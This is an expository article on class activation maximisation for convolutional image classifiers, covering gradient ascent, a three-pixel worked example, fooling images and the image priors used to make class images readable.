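# Class activation maximisation for explaining convolutional networks and debugging their training

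## What class activation maximisation is and what makes it a global explanation

Class activation maximisation inspects a trained image classifier. It leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for an input image that gets a high score for one chosen class, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Researchers read the resulting synthetic picture, called the class image, as roughly showing what the classifier has learned to respond to in that class. Some have also used class images to check training, reasoning that a fault in a network's data or settings should make its class images look visibly wrong.

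### Networks, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, normally three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). A colour picture 227 pixels square has 154,587 numbers. The classifier turns this list into a much shorter one, with one number per class.

A convolutional network does this in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In convolutional layers, a small set of weights slides across the picture, and the activation at each position measures how strongly the weights' pattern is present there. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), describes a progression from early layers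 that respond to edges and corners, through layers that respond to components such as a door or a leaf, to final layers that respond to entire buildings or trees.

The last layer produces the class scores, also known as logits. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

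Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the scores 5 for "dumbbell", 3 for "barbell" and 1 for "banana". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the last two scores fell to −5 while the dumbbell score stayed at 5, the dumbbell probability would rise above 0.999, although the evidence for a dumbbell had not increased.

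During training, a computer repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training accuracy is the share of these images that the trained network classifies correctly. Validation accuracy is the same share for images kept out of training. It matters more because a network can overfit, meaning that it does very well on its training images but poorly on new ones. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, which had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million ImageNet images. Its highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of validation images, slightly better than an earlier, well-known network of similar design.

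Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. For any image, a computer can therefore calculate how quickly a class score would rise or fall as each pixel value increases. Together, these rates of change form the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Training uses a different gradient, that of the error with respect to the weights, but backpropagation computes both.

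### The definition and where it came from

In symbols, class activation maximisation looks for

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x S_c(x)$$

that is, for the image $x$ at which the score of class $c$ is highest, with the weights fixed at the values they had after training. Only the pixels vary. The target is normally the score and not the probability, for the reason that the dumbbell arithmetic illustrates: a search for high probability can succeed by pushing the other classes down. Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability as well and found the resulting images less distinct.

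On its own, the formula often has no solution, because the score can keep growing as pixel values grow. For example, suppose the score is linear, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per pixel value. An image that resembles $w$ scores well, and increasing its contrast always raises the score further. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ for extreme pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, stops this growth and makes the best image $w/(2\lambda)$, which is a scaled picture of the classifier's weights.

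A deep network has no formula for the image that maximises a class score. The score has many separate peaks over the space of images. The search starts from some image and follows the gradient uphill until it reaches one of these peaks. The objective is written as an argmax, but the search finds a high point near its path, which may not be the highest overall. Getting a readable image requires further constraints.

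Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They applied it to hidden units, the ones between input and output, in two kinds of network trained without labels. They used small images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and patches of natural scenes (12 × 12 pixels). They reasoned that the pattern that activates a unit most could be a good first-order description of what the unit does. They ran the search from nine random starting images and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern for a given unit. When the patches were 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed.

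They already wanted to compare networks, and hoped that such pictures would help explain differences in test error. They also gave an example of why a network shouldn't be judged by its first layer alone. The first-layer weights of one network lacked the sparse, smooth structure of those in the network they compared it with, and they might have dismissed it as a bad model from those weights alone, but they changed their minds after seeing pictures from its second and third layers.

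Simonyan and colleagues moved the method from hidden units to classes and, to their knowledge, were the first to apply it to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Labels made this step easy because they determine which output unit stands for which class, whereas an earlier team working with an unlabelled network had needed a separate set of annotated pictures to find the right unit. Simonyan and colleagues called the result class model visualisation. In *ShapeShop*, Hohman, Hodas and Chau (2017) use the name "class activation maximization" for the same procedure, which they hope will produce an image showing the prototype of the class. Their example, the class image for "ocean liner" in the widely used network VGG16, contains a recognisable ship next to a blurred shape that they tentatively took for the Statue of Liberty or a distant building.

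### Global and local explanation

In explainable AI, a local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes what the model responds to in general. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a loan example. For one applicant, income alone may explain the decision, because the model would probably treat anyone with that income the same way, whatever their age. Income is then a good local explanation, but it can still be a poor guide to the model as a whole if other applicants' outcomes depend on how several features combine.

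Most authors who classify activation maximisation call it a global explanation method. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, do so because heatmap methods analyse individual predictions and need data to work on, while activation maximisation displays features the network has learned. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment*, make the same distinction but object that the method is qualitative and offers no rigorous way to compare models.

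Class activation maximisation can be called global because it needs no photograph to explain and its result concerns the class itself. As Simonyan and colleagues wrote, a class image "is not specific to any particular image". This fits the fairly broad usage in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), which counts an explanation as global if its subject is the model rather than an individual input, even if it covers only a single neuron.

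Stricter definitions of a global explanation exclude class activation maximisation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the original one well over the whole region of inputs that matter for the task, and a local explanation as one that does so within a small distance of a single input. A class image fits neither definition because it is an input, and nobody can use it to predict how the network will score another image.

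The linear classifier is an exception. Its class image displays every weight the class has, so anyone with the image, the penalty $\lambda$ and the constant $b$ could compute the class score of any photograph. In a deep network, the image marks only one of many high points of the class score. It doesn't show how high the others are, how the score behaves on the middling photographs that a network mostly handles, or which features lower the score. That point may also lie far from anything a camera would record, outside the region of inputs that the strict definition covers.

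*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the wider family of such methods, notes that optimisation generally yields "just one extremely positive example". Repeating the search is a weaker safeguard against this limitation than it seems. A class can have several quite different looks, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that searches from different random images often converge on similar results. Ten matching class images may therefore be due to the search method as much as to a lack of variety in the class.

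### What other methods would return for "dumbbell"

In a famous example, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images to maximise a Google network's activation for the class "dumbbell". The images did contain dumbbells, but with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report checking those photographs, but their reasoning shows how a class image can be used to diagnose a training problem. If they were right, the arm was a spurious cue, meaning something that appears with the class in the training data but is not part of it.

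Class activation mapping, the method most easily mistaken for this one, starts from a photograph and returns a heatmap laid over it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds the class scores through a simple sum over positions. If $f_k(i,j)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links the unit to class $c$, the map is

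$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(i,j)$$

The map's values add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so they show how much each region of that photograph contributed to the score. For a picture of an athlete lifting a dumbbell, the map would show whether the forearm contributed. It could show nothing about arms for a picture of a dumbbell alone on the floor, because the picture contains no arm. Zhou and colleagues show a map for the related class "barbell", in which the plates are highlighted. They also had to remove layers from standard networks, add new ones and train the modified networks further, which typically lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Class activation maximisation requires no changes to the network.

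A saliency map, the second technique in the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, is more closely related to class activation maximisation, since it uses the same gradient. The computer calculates the gradient of the dumbbell score once, at a given photograph, and displays its size at each pixel. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Class activation maximisation calculates this gradient repeatedly and changes the picture each time. For a linear classifier, the two techniques would give nearly the same picture, because the gradient is $w$ for every input. In a deep network the gradient depends on the picture, so a saliency map explains only one photograph.

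Instead of synthesising an image, a developer could search a collection for the real photographs with the highest dumbbell scores. A large collection can also show the whole range from strong to weak responses. But if the top nine photographs all show athletes in a gym, the developer cannot tell whether the metal, the arm or the gym raised the score. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, since it could be responding to either the bird or the branch. According to *Feature Visualization*, synthesis can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. An arm in a synthesised picture is better evidence that arms raise the score than an arm in a photograph, because the arm would have been in the photograph whether or not it affected the score.

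DeepDream, introduced in the same blog post as the dumbbell example, resembles class activation maximisation in that it changes an image by following a gradient. However, it usually starts from an existing photograph and does not target a class. The user picks a layer, and the procedure amplifies whatever that layer already detects. When Mordvintsev and colleagues gave their network a photograph of clouds, it produced animals because it had been trained mostly on pictures of animals.

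### Two methods under one name

The similarity of the names has misled teachers as well as students. CAM is the usual abbreviation for class activation mapping, but it fits class activation maximisation equally well. *Interpretation Methods for Image Classification*, a lecture by Protopapas in Harvard's data science course AC295, has a section called "Class Activation Maximization (CAM)" that credits Zhou and colleagues and explains the heatmap method. The section's summary classifies CAM as local, which is correct for heatmaps, but class activation maximisation is usually classified as global. The same lecture covers actual activation maximisation under two other titles, once as "Class Model Visualization" among the saliency maps and once as "Activation Maximization", applied to filters and layers.

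In the Stanford lecture *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, Katanforoosh distinguishes heatmaps from class activation maximisation with the example of a zoo that has bought an animal classifier. The staff are convinced by heatmaps that the network locates the animals correctly, but then ask whether it understands what a dog is. To answer this, Katanforoosh uses gradient ascent on the "dog" score, without a photograph.

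## How gradient ascent builds an image for a class

Class activation maximisation makes its picture by gradient ascent. The computer moves every pixel value of a starting image a little way along the gradient of the class score, then repeats the process on the new image. One round looks like this:

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the current image, the fraction is the gradient of the class score, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive step size that the user chooses. To visualise a hidden unit, the user replaces $S_c$ with that unit's activation.

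### Starting, stepping and stopping

The starting image usually has little or no content. Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros. They had trained their network on images with the average training image subtracted, so zeros represented that average, which they added back to the final result. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) also began with the average image but added very faint random noise to break the symmetry. Erhan and colleagues used pure noise, drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1.

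Each round begins with a forward pass, in which the computer runs the image through the network and records every unit's activation and the class score. The backward pass then starts at the class score and works back one layer at a time, calculating how much the score would change if each activation rose slightly. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. During the backward pass, a ReLU passes the rate of change back unaltered if its input was positive and passes back zero if its input was negative, since a small change in a negative input would leave the output at zero. When the backward pass reaches the pixels, the gradient is complete and the computer updates the image.

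The rule does not set a stopping point. Erhan and colleagues ended the ascent once the activation had almost stopped rising. It could level off because they rescaled the image after every step to the average size (norm) of the examples in the dataset. Others fix the number of steps in advance. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) always uses 1,000 steps, while the example in *Visualizing Dense layer using ActivationMaximization*, a guide to the tf-keras-vis software package, uses 200. Without a graphics processor, that example took about two minutes to reach a score of 81 for the bird class "ouzel" in VGG16.

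The number and size of the steps strongly affect the final score. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) ran searches on ResNet18, an 18-layer network. Without further constraints, the average class score was about 40 after 10 steps and 300 after 500. A class image's score therefore means little without knowing the number and size of the steps.

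Training changes the weights instead:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is another step size, and $L$ is the error on a batch of labelled images. The sign is negative because training is meant to reduce the error. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, while each input image has 150,528 pixel values, so the image search adjusts far fewer numbers, but it isn't necessarily easier. Linse and colleagues point out that thousands or millions of images contribute to the error that training reduces, whereas the image search depends on one image and one fixed set of weights.

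### A worked example with three pixels

A very small network is enough to show both how the search works and how it fails. It has three pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3), \quad A = 2h_1 - h_2, \quad B = h_2$$

A pixel value of zero is mid-grey, positive values are brighter, and negative values are darker. Each hidden unit is on when a pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right.

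Suppose the search for class A starts at (0.2, 0.1, 0). Both hidden units output 0.1, so A is 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and B is also 0.1. In the backward pass, $h_1$ has a rate of 2 and $h_2$ a rate of −1. $h_1$ passes 2 to the first pixel and −2 to the second, while $h_2$ passes −1 to the second pixel and 1 to the third. Adding the contributions to each pixel gives the gradient (2, −3, 1).

With a step size of 0.1, the new image is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1). Now $h_1$ is 0.6 and $h_2$ is 0, so A has risen from 0.1 to 1.2. Extrapolating from the gradient gives 1.5, because the expected rise is the step size times the sum of the squared gradient entries, or 0.1 × 14. The actual rise was smaller because $h_2$ reached zero a quarter of the way through the step and could fall no further. A gradient is only reliable close to the image where it was calculated.

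From here on the gradient is (2, −2, 0). A rises by 0.8 with every step and has no upper limit, while the first pixel gets ever brighter and the second ever darker. Subtracting the penalty $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values, gives the search somewhere to end. Where $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, the search now maximises

$$2x_1 - 2x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_3^2$$

The rates of change for the three pixels are $2 - 2x_1$, $-2 - 2x_2$ and $-2x_3$, which are all zero at (1, −1, 0). There $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 0, so A = 4, and subtracting the penalty of 2 gives an objective of 2. No other image does better, since $h_2$ can only lower A and (1, −1, 0) is the best image for $h_1$ alone. From (0.2, 0.1, 0), the first penalised step leads to (0.36, −0.22, 0.1). Each later step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the maximum, and after 20 of these later steps A is 3.97.

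The class image for A is thus a bright pixel, a dark pixel and a grey one. It represents $h_1$ well, but it doesn't show that A falls when the second pixel is brighter than the third. A network with $A = 2h_1$ would have the same class image.

A different starting image can prevent the search from moving. At (0, 0.1, 0.2), where brightness increases from left to right, both hidden units have an input of −0.1 and output zero. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0), so the image never changes, whatever the step size, and A stays at 0 even though much higher scores exist. The penalty doesn't help, because it only shrinks the image towards uniform grey. In this example, the units are off because of the starting image and would respond to others. Training can also leave a unit off for every realistic image, which is a fault in the network.

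### Score, probability or log probability

So far the search has maximised the class score. It could also maximise the softmax probability $P_c$ or the logarithm of that probability. Both have their highest value at the same image, but their gradients differ in length:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\,\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x}$$

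The gradient of class $c$'s log-probability is the gradient of its score minus the average of all the classes' score gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. The gradient of the probability is the log-probability gradient multiplied by $P_c$.

At (0.2, 0.1, 0), the two classes have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.5. The score gradients are (2, −3, 1) for A and (0, 1, −1) for B, and their average is (1, −1, 0). Subtracting this average from A's score gradient gives the gradient of A's log probability, (1, −2, 1). Multiplying that by A's probability, 0.5, gives the gradient of the probability itself, (0.5, −1, 0.5). The table below adds an image for which A is very unlikely and one for which A is nearly certain.

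| Image | Probability of A | Gradient of score | Gradient of probability | Gradient of log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.5 | (2, −3, 1) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) | (1, −2, 1) |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0.00005 | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −0.00009, 0.00009) | (0, −2, 2) |
| (2.5, −2.5, 0) | 0.99995 | (2, −2, 0) | (0.00009, −0.00009, 0) | (0.00009, −0.00009, 0) |

When A is very unlikely, the factor $P_c$ makes the probability gradient almost vanish. From (0, 5, 0), a hundred steps of size 0.1 would change no pixel by more than a thousandth. This matters at the start of a search in a network with 1,000 classes, where a featureless image may give each class a probability of around 0.001. The gradient of the log probability lacks that factor, so it avoids the problem. When A is nearly certain, the weighted average consists almost entirely of A's own gradient and cancels it, so the gradients of the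 probability and the log probability both almost vanish, while the score gradient keeps its length.

Maximising the score has a different weakness, which is that its gradient does not depend on the scores of other classes, so the search can raise those as well. In their survey of the field, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the score for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that also scores highly for "impala", a similar antelope, and possibly even higher. If the two classes have a probability of about 0.5 each, the gradient of the log probability for "hartebeest" is half the difference between their score gradients. Features that raise both scores equally, such as a generic antelope body, cancel out, leaving those that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala. A developer may therefore prefer the score for finding out what the network associates with hartebeests in general,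 and the log probability for finding out why it confuses the two animals.

Several checks suggest that unwanted classes are an occasional problem. Erhan and colleagues tested each hidden unit's best pattern on all the other units in their sample and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. When Linse and colleagues used an improved search to maximise class scores on ResNet18, the network assigned almost all the images to the intended class.

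Simonyan and colleagues thought other classes were the reason they got less distinct images when they maximised the probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, instead suspected the vanishing gradient and reported that the log probability worked well. The formulas support their explanation, because the gradients of the probability and the log probability always point in the same direction and differ only in length. Other classes affect both equally, so they can't explain why one would work where the other fails. However, Nguyen and colleagues used the log probability together with a second network that helped to draw the image, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A small gradient also doesn't necessarily make the search fail, since Nguyen and colleagues maximised the probability itself in their 2014 experiments and reached 99.99%.

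Practitioners still mostly maximise the class score rather than the softmax probability. Zhu and Cangelosi do so for the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues, and in the tf-keras-vis guide, users replace the softmax function with a linear one before they start.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

On a real network, unconstrained ascent reliably finds images with high scores, but people can rarely recognise anything in them. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a search for "bell pepper" began with random noise and ended with a different pattern of fine-grained noise, which the network classified as a bell pepper. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) lists the typical features of such images: extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs without any overall structure.

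In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a version of AlexNet, an influential early ImageNet network, that had learned to classify 1,000 kinds of object. This produced mostly unrecognisable images, which they called fooling images, that the network assigned to the intended class with 99.99% confidence. The network's median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. With a penalty on large pixel values, the images became more recognisable, and average confidence fell slightly to 98.6%. With stronger smoothing, confidence never reached 99% for many classes.

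They also produced fooling images without gradients, using evolutionary algorithms that change images at random and keep the ones the network classifies with the highest confidence. Changing individual pixels worked for only some ImageNet classes. After 20,000 generations, 45 classes had images with confidence above 99%, but the median across classes was 21.6%. A method that draws regular shapes and repeated patterns reached a median of 88.1% in 5,000 generations. These results suggest that the network gives high scores to many images that don't look like photographs.

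Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy. A synthetic image deep inside the "starfish" region can therefore get a very high probability for that class without resembling any starfish in the training set. A model that also learned how probable each image is could reject such a picture as implausible, but an ordinary classifier does not learn this.

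A second explanation is that small changes to many pixels add up. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the abundance of such images to the locally linear behaviour of networks, citing Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose that changing any one pixel value by one brightness level changes the score by 0.0001. If the computer moves all 154,587 values of a 227 × 227 colour picture by one level in the direction that raises the score, and the network behaves linearly over so small a change, the score rises by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically alter the score by about 0.04. This is why a network can cope with ordinary camera noise and still respond strongly to small changes chosen using the gradient.

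The noise tends to be fine-grained because, as Zhu and Cangelosi note, the gradient often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images consist mainly of low frequencies. The three-pixel network is a small example. Its units measure differences between neighbouring pixels, so its class image has a bright pixel next to a dark one.

Szegedy and colleagues had found a closely related effect in 2013. They started from a photograph that the network classified correctly and searched for a tiny change that would make it choose another class. In one example, the network classified a slightly altered photograph of a school bus as an "ostrich". These altered photographs are called adversarial examples. According to the summary by Goodfellow and colleagues, the changes on datasets such as ImageNet were too small for people to see, and the same example often misled networks with other architectures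 or training data. Simple linear classifiers had the same weakness, so depth isn't the cause.

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) links the unrealistic look of class images to random starts and to the lack of any measure to keep the search near real pictures. The second factor seems to matter more, because Nguyen and colleagues still got fooling images when they started from the average photograph, and Szegedy and colleagues didn't get convincing ostriches even when they started from real photographs.

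Some evolved fooling images, however, contain real features of their class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background or a remote control's grid of buttons. The search only needs to produce features that distinguish the class from others, without arranging them into a whole object. Repeating a feature can also raise the network's confidence, which often dropped a little when Nguyen and colleagues removed extra copies. This helps explain why class images tend to contain scattered fragments where a photograph would show one object.

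They also tested the same pictures on a second network with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For ImageNet, the two networks gave the same label to 64% of the evolved images on average, but both were more than 99% confident in only 6%. So the pictures partly reflect what networks generally learn about a class and partly what is peculiar to one network.

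Plain gradient ascent normally produces noise, so a noisy class image is not evidence of a training fault. A network for handwritten digits that misread only 0.94% of test images was just as easy to fool. Retraining it with fooling images as an extra class didn't help, even after 15 rounds, but a single round lowered the ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. To reduce the noise, users add constraints such as smoothing before they try to interpret the images.

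### Local maxima and restarts

A search can also stall at too low a score. In the three-pixel network, a search for A from (0, 0.3, 0) raises the score from −0.3 to −0.1 and then to 0, with the image at (0, 0.1, 0.2). Both hidden units are then off, so the search stalls. If all three pixels start at random values from the same range and the steps are small, 5 in 12 searches stall at a score of 0.

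The usual remedy is to run the search several times from different random images. Here, ten searches would all stall only about once in 6,000 attempts. For runs that end in different places, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the images, showing them all, or keeping the one with the highest activation. They chose the last option. Different runs reached similar activations, which they took as a sign that each unit might have only one main peak.

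Later networks gave less consistent results. In the 2014 experiments, different samples of very faint starting noise produced visibly different images for the same class. Yosinski and colleagues saw this variety as useful because it can show which changes in appearance a unit still responds to. Searches could produce this variety and still tend to converge on similar pictures if many peaks differ in detail but look broadly alike.

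Linse and colleagues argue that the problem is more serious than earlier work assumed. They constructed simple functions whose best image is known to be completely white, and showed that gradient ascent fails to find it. If the score is the sum of a ReLU applied to each pixel, pixels with negative starting values never change. They call this the problem of sparse gradients, and it stops the three-pixel network at (0, 0.1, 0.2).

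Leaky ReLUs multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. This preserves the gradient but causes what Linse and colleagues call a race of patterns. With a slope of 0.1, a dark pixel brightens a tenth as fast as a bright one, so a search with a fixed number of steps may show only the patterns that grow quickly.

Their third problem is true local maxima. One of their functions is

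$$f(x) = \sum_i \left[\mathrm{LReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2\,x_i)\right]$$

where LReLU is a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 and pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). A white pixel contributes 0.98, a black one 0.1 and a mid-grey one 0. A pixel that starts even slightly darker than grey therefore improves by turning black, and gradient ascent never brings it back.

Restarts don't help with this function. In a large image of random noise, about half the pixels start on the dark side, so nearly every search ends with an average of about 0.54 per pixel when 0.98 was possible. Agreement between restarts, which reassured Erhan and colleagues, therefore doesn't prove that a search has found the highest peak.

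Linse and colleagues propose ProxyGrad, which uses the original network for the forward pass, so the scores are unaffected, but treats each ReLU as leaky in the backward pass. Units that are off then pass back a weakened signal instead of zero. With a backward slope of 0.1, the gradient at the stalled image (0, 0.1, 0.2) is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1). After three steps of size 0.1, the image becomes (0.06, 0.01, 0.23), $h_1$ turns on, and the usual ascent begins.

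On ResNet18, ProxyGrad raised the average class score after 500 steps from about 300 to 330. With slight blurring and rotation added to the search, it raised the score from about 100 to 130. So the ordinary search had also stopped short on a real trained network. Nobody knows by how much, because the highest possible score is unknown and the white-image functions are deliberately difficult cases. Linse (2025) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification*, that the result depends strongly on the starting image. He suggests that this may be why some researchers have succeeded with carefully chosen starting images, such as the average of a group of similar photographs.

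Changing the search settings can also change what the image contains, even when the network's weights stay the same. When Linse and colleagues set the backward slope to 0.3, well above the best range, the image for "poncho" filled with something like animal faces. They suspect that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the gradient.

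## How constraints make the image readable, and what they add to it

To get a readable picture instead of noise, researchers give the search a second aim besides a high class score. Anything that steers it towards smooth or natural-looking images is an image prior. The simplest kind is a penalty $R(x)$ for some unwanted property, so that the search maximises

$$S_c(x) - R(x)$$

Alternatively, the computer alters the image directly in every round with an operation $r$, such as a slight blur:

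$$x \leftarrow r(x) + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

As Nguyen and colleagues explain in their 2019 survey, the second form is more general because $r$ can be an operation that has no gradient. With either form, the finished image depends on the prior as well as the network, so a developer who wants to judge the network has to separate their effects.

### Penalties and blurring

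The squared penalty, $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, curbs extreme values by shrinking every pixel slightly towards grey in each round, but it does not depend on how the values are arranged. In a 10 × 10 image with 50 white pixels (1) and 50 black ones (−1), the squared values add up to 100 whether the pixels form a checkerboard or two solid halves.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels instead:

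$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\right)$$

The checkerboard now costs 360 and the two halves only 20. This penalty therefore suppresses fine noise but tolerates a few sharp edges.

A constraint can also add features to the image. In the three-pixel network from the previous section, the best image for class A under the squared penalty $\lVert x\rVert^2$ was (1, −1, 0). Subtracting half the total variation as well moves the best image to (0.75, −0.5, −0.25). The third pixel is now dark, although small changes to it have no effect on the score for A at that point. It is dark only because the total variation penalty pulls it towards its dark neighbour, so the wider dark area is not evidence about class A.

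Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. Repeated blurring preserves fine detail only where the gradient restores it faster than the blur removes it. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image, so that edges already in the image stay sharp.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of size

Fine noise raises the score only if every pixel is in exactly the right place. Many researchers exploit this by shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly at random before each gradient calculation. Over many rounds, the search then roughly maximises the average score over all these changes:

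$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[S_c(\tau(x))\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a random change. Stripes one pixel wide swap their bright and dark lines when the image moves by one pixel, so what raised the score in one round may lower it in the next. A stripe 20 pixels wide hardly changes.

This remedy is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a search with random changes after each step. *SALVE* (2025) combines padding, shifting, resizing, rotation and cropping with total variation and a squared penalty. Both papers visualise directions or features inside a network, but the same priors apply to class scores.

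### Building the image from waves

An image can be written as a sum of waves, where low-frequency waves make up its broad areas and high-frequency waves make up its fine detail. Zhu and Cangelosi store one complex number per wave in a table $z$, turn the table into an image with the inverse Fourier transform, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, and apply gradient ascent to $z$.

Zhu and Cangelosi credit representing the image as a sum of Fourier waves with suppressing noise, but this can do little by itself. If all waves have the same scale, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinate axes, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would with pixels. Weighting the waves changes that path. If each wave is multiplied by a weight $w_f$ when the image is built, a step changes that wave by $w_f^2$ times its gradient. With weights of $1/f$, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred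 times more slowly for the same gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi's published algorithm has no such weights, so its random shifts, rotations and resizing probably suppress more of the noise.

Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deep Network with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, go further with a method called MACO. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. They hold the magnitudes $m$ at values typical of natural images and search only over the phases $\varphi$:

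$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_\varphi S_c\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\,e^{i\varphi})\right)$$

The search cannot strengthen the fine noise, but it can line up the wave crests to form edges and shapes. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), earlier methods relied on tricks that were hard to scale to deeper networks. MACO avoids these tricks without needing a learned model of images. However, if a network did respond to an unusual amount of fine texture, the fixed magnitudes would keep that texture out of the image.

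*VITAL* (Gorgun et al., 2025) uses real images more directly. It adjusts the synthetic image until the activations it causes have a similar distribution to those caused by 50 real images. In two user studies, the resulting images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, though some resemble paintings. If the real images all show the target class, that class's usual backgrounds may also appear in the synthetic image.

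Zhu and Cangelosi tried their method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The smallest convolutional network, MobileNet, tended to repeat motifs, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries. Fel and colleagues likewise found that a vision transformer was the hardest network in their study for people to interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse look to the way transformers combine information from the whole picture. But they also note that large models are harder to optimise, and their transformer was by far the largest of the four, with 86 million weights against MobileNet's 4.2 million. The diffuse look could therefore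 come from the transformer's architecture, its size or both.

### A second network that draws the image

The hand-made priors mainly correct local properties such as smoothness and colour, so a search for "bell pepper" may still scatter pieces of pepper across the picture. To address this, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over the input to a second network, the generator, which produces the image (*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, 2016).

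The generator's input is a code of 4,096 numbers, which are the activations of the first fully connected layer in CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their codes. Its reconstructions had to match the photographs' pixels and their features inside CaffeNet, and fool another network that was learning to tell reconstructions from real photographs.

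To make a class image, Nguyen and colleagues hold the weights of both the generator $G$ and the classifier fixed and look for the code

$$y^\star = \arg\max_y \left(S_c(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

In each round, the generator draws an image from the current code and the classifier scores it. The backward pass runs through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. The computer adjusts the code and clips every number in it to between zero and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of validation photographs. Clipping improved the images substantially.

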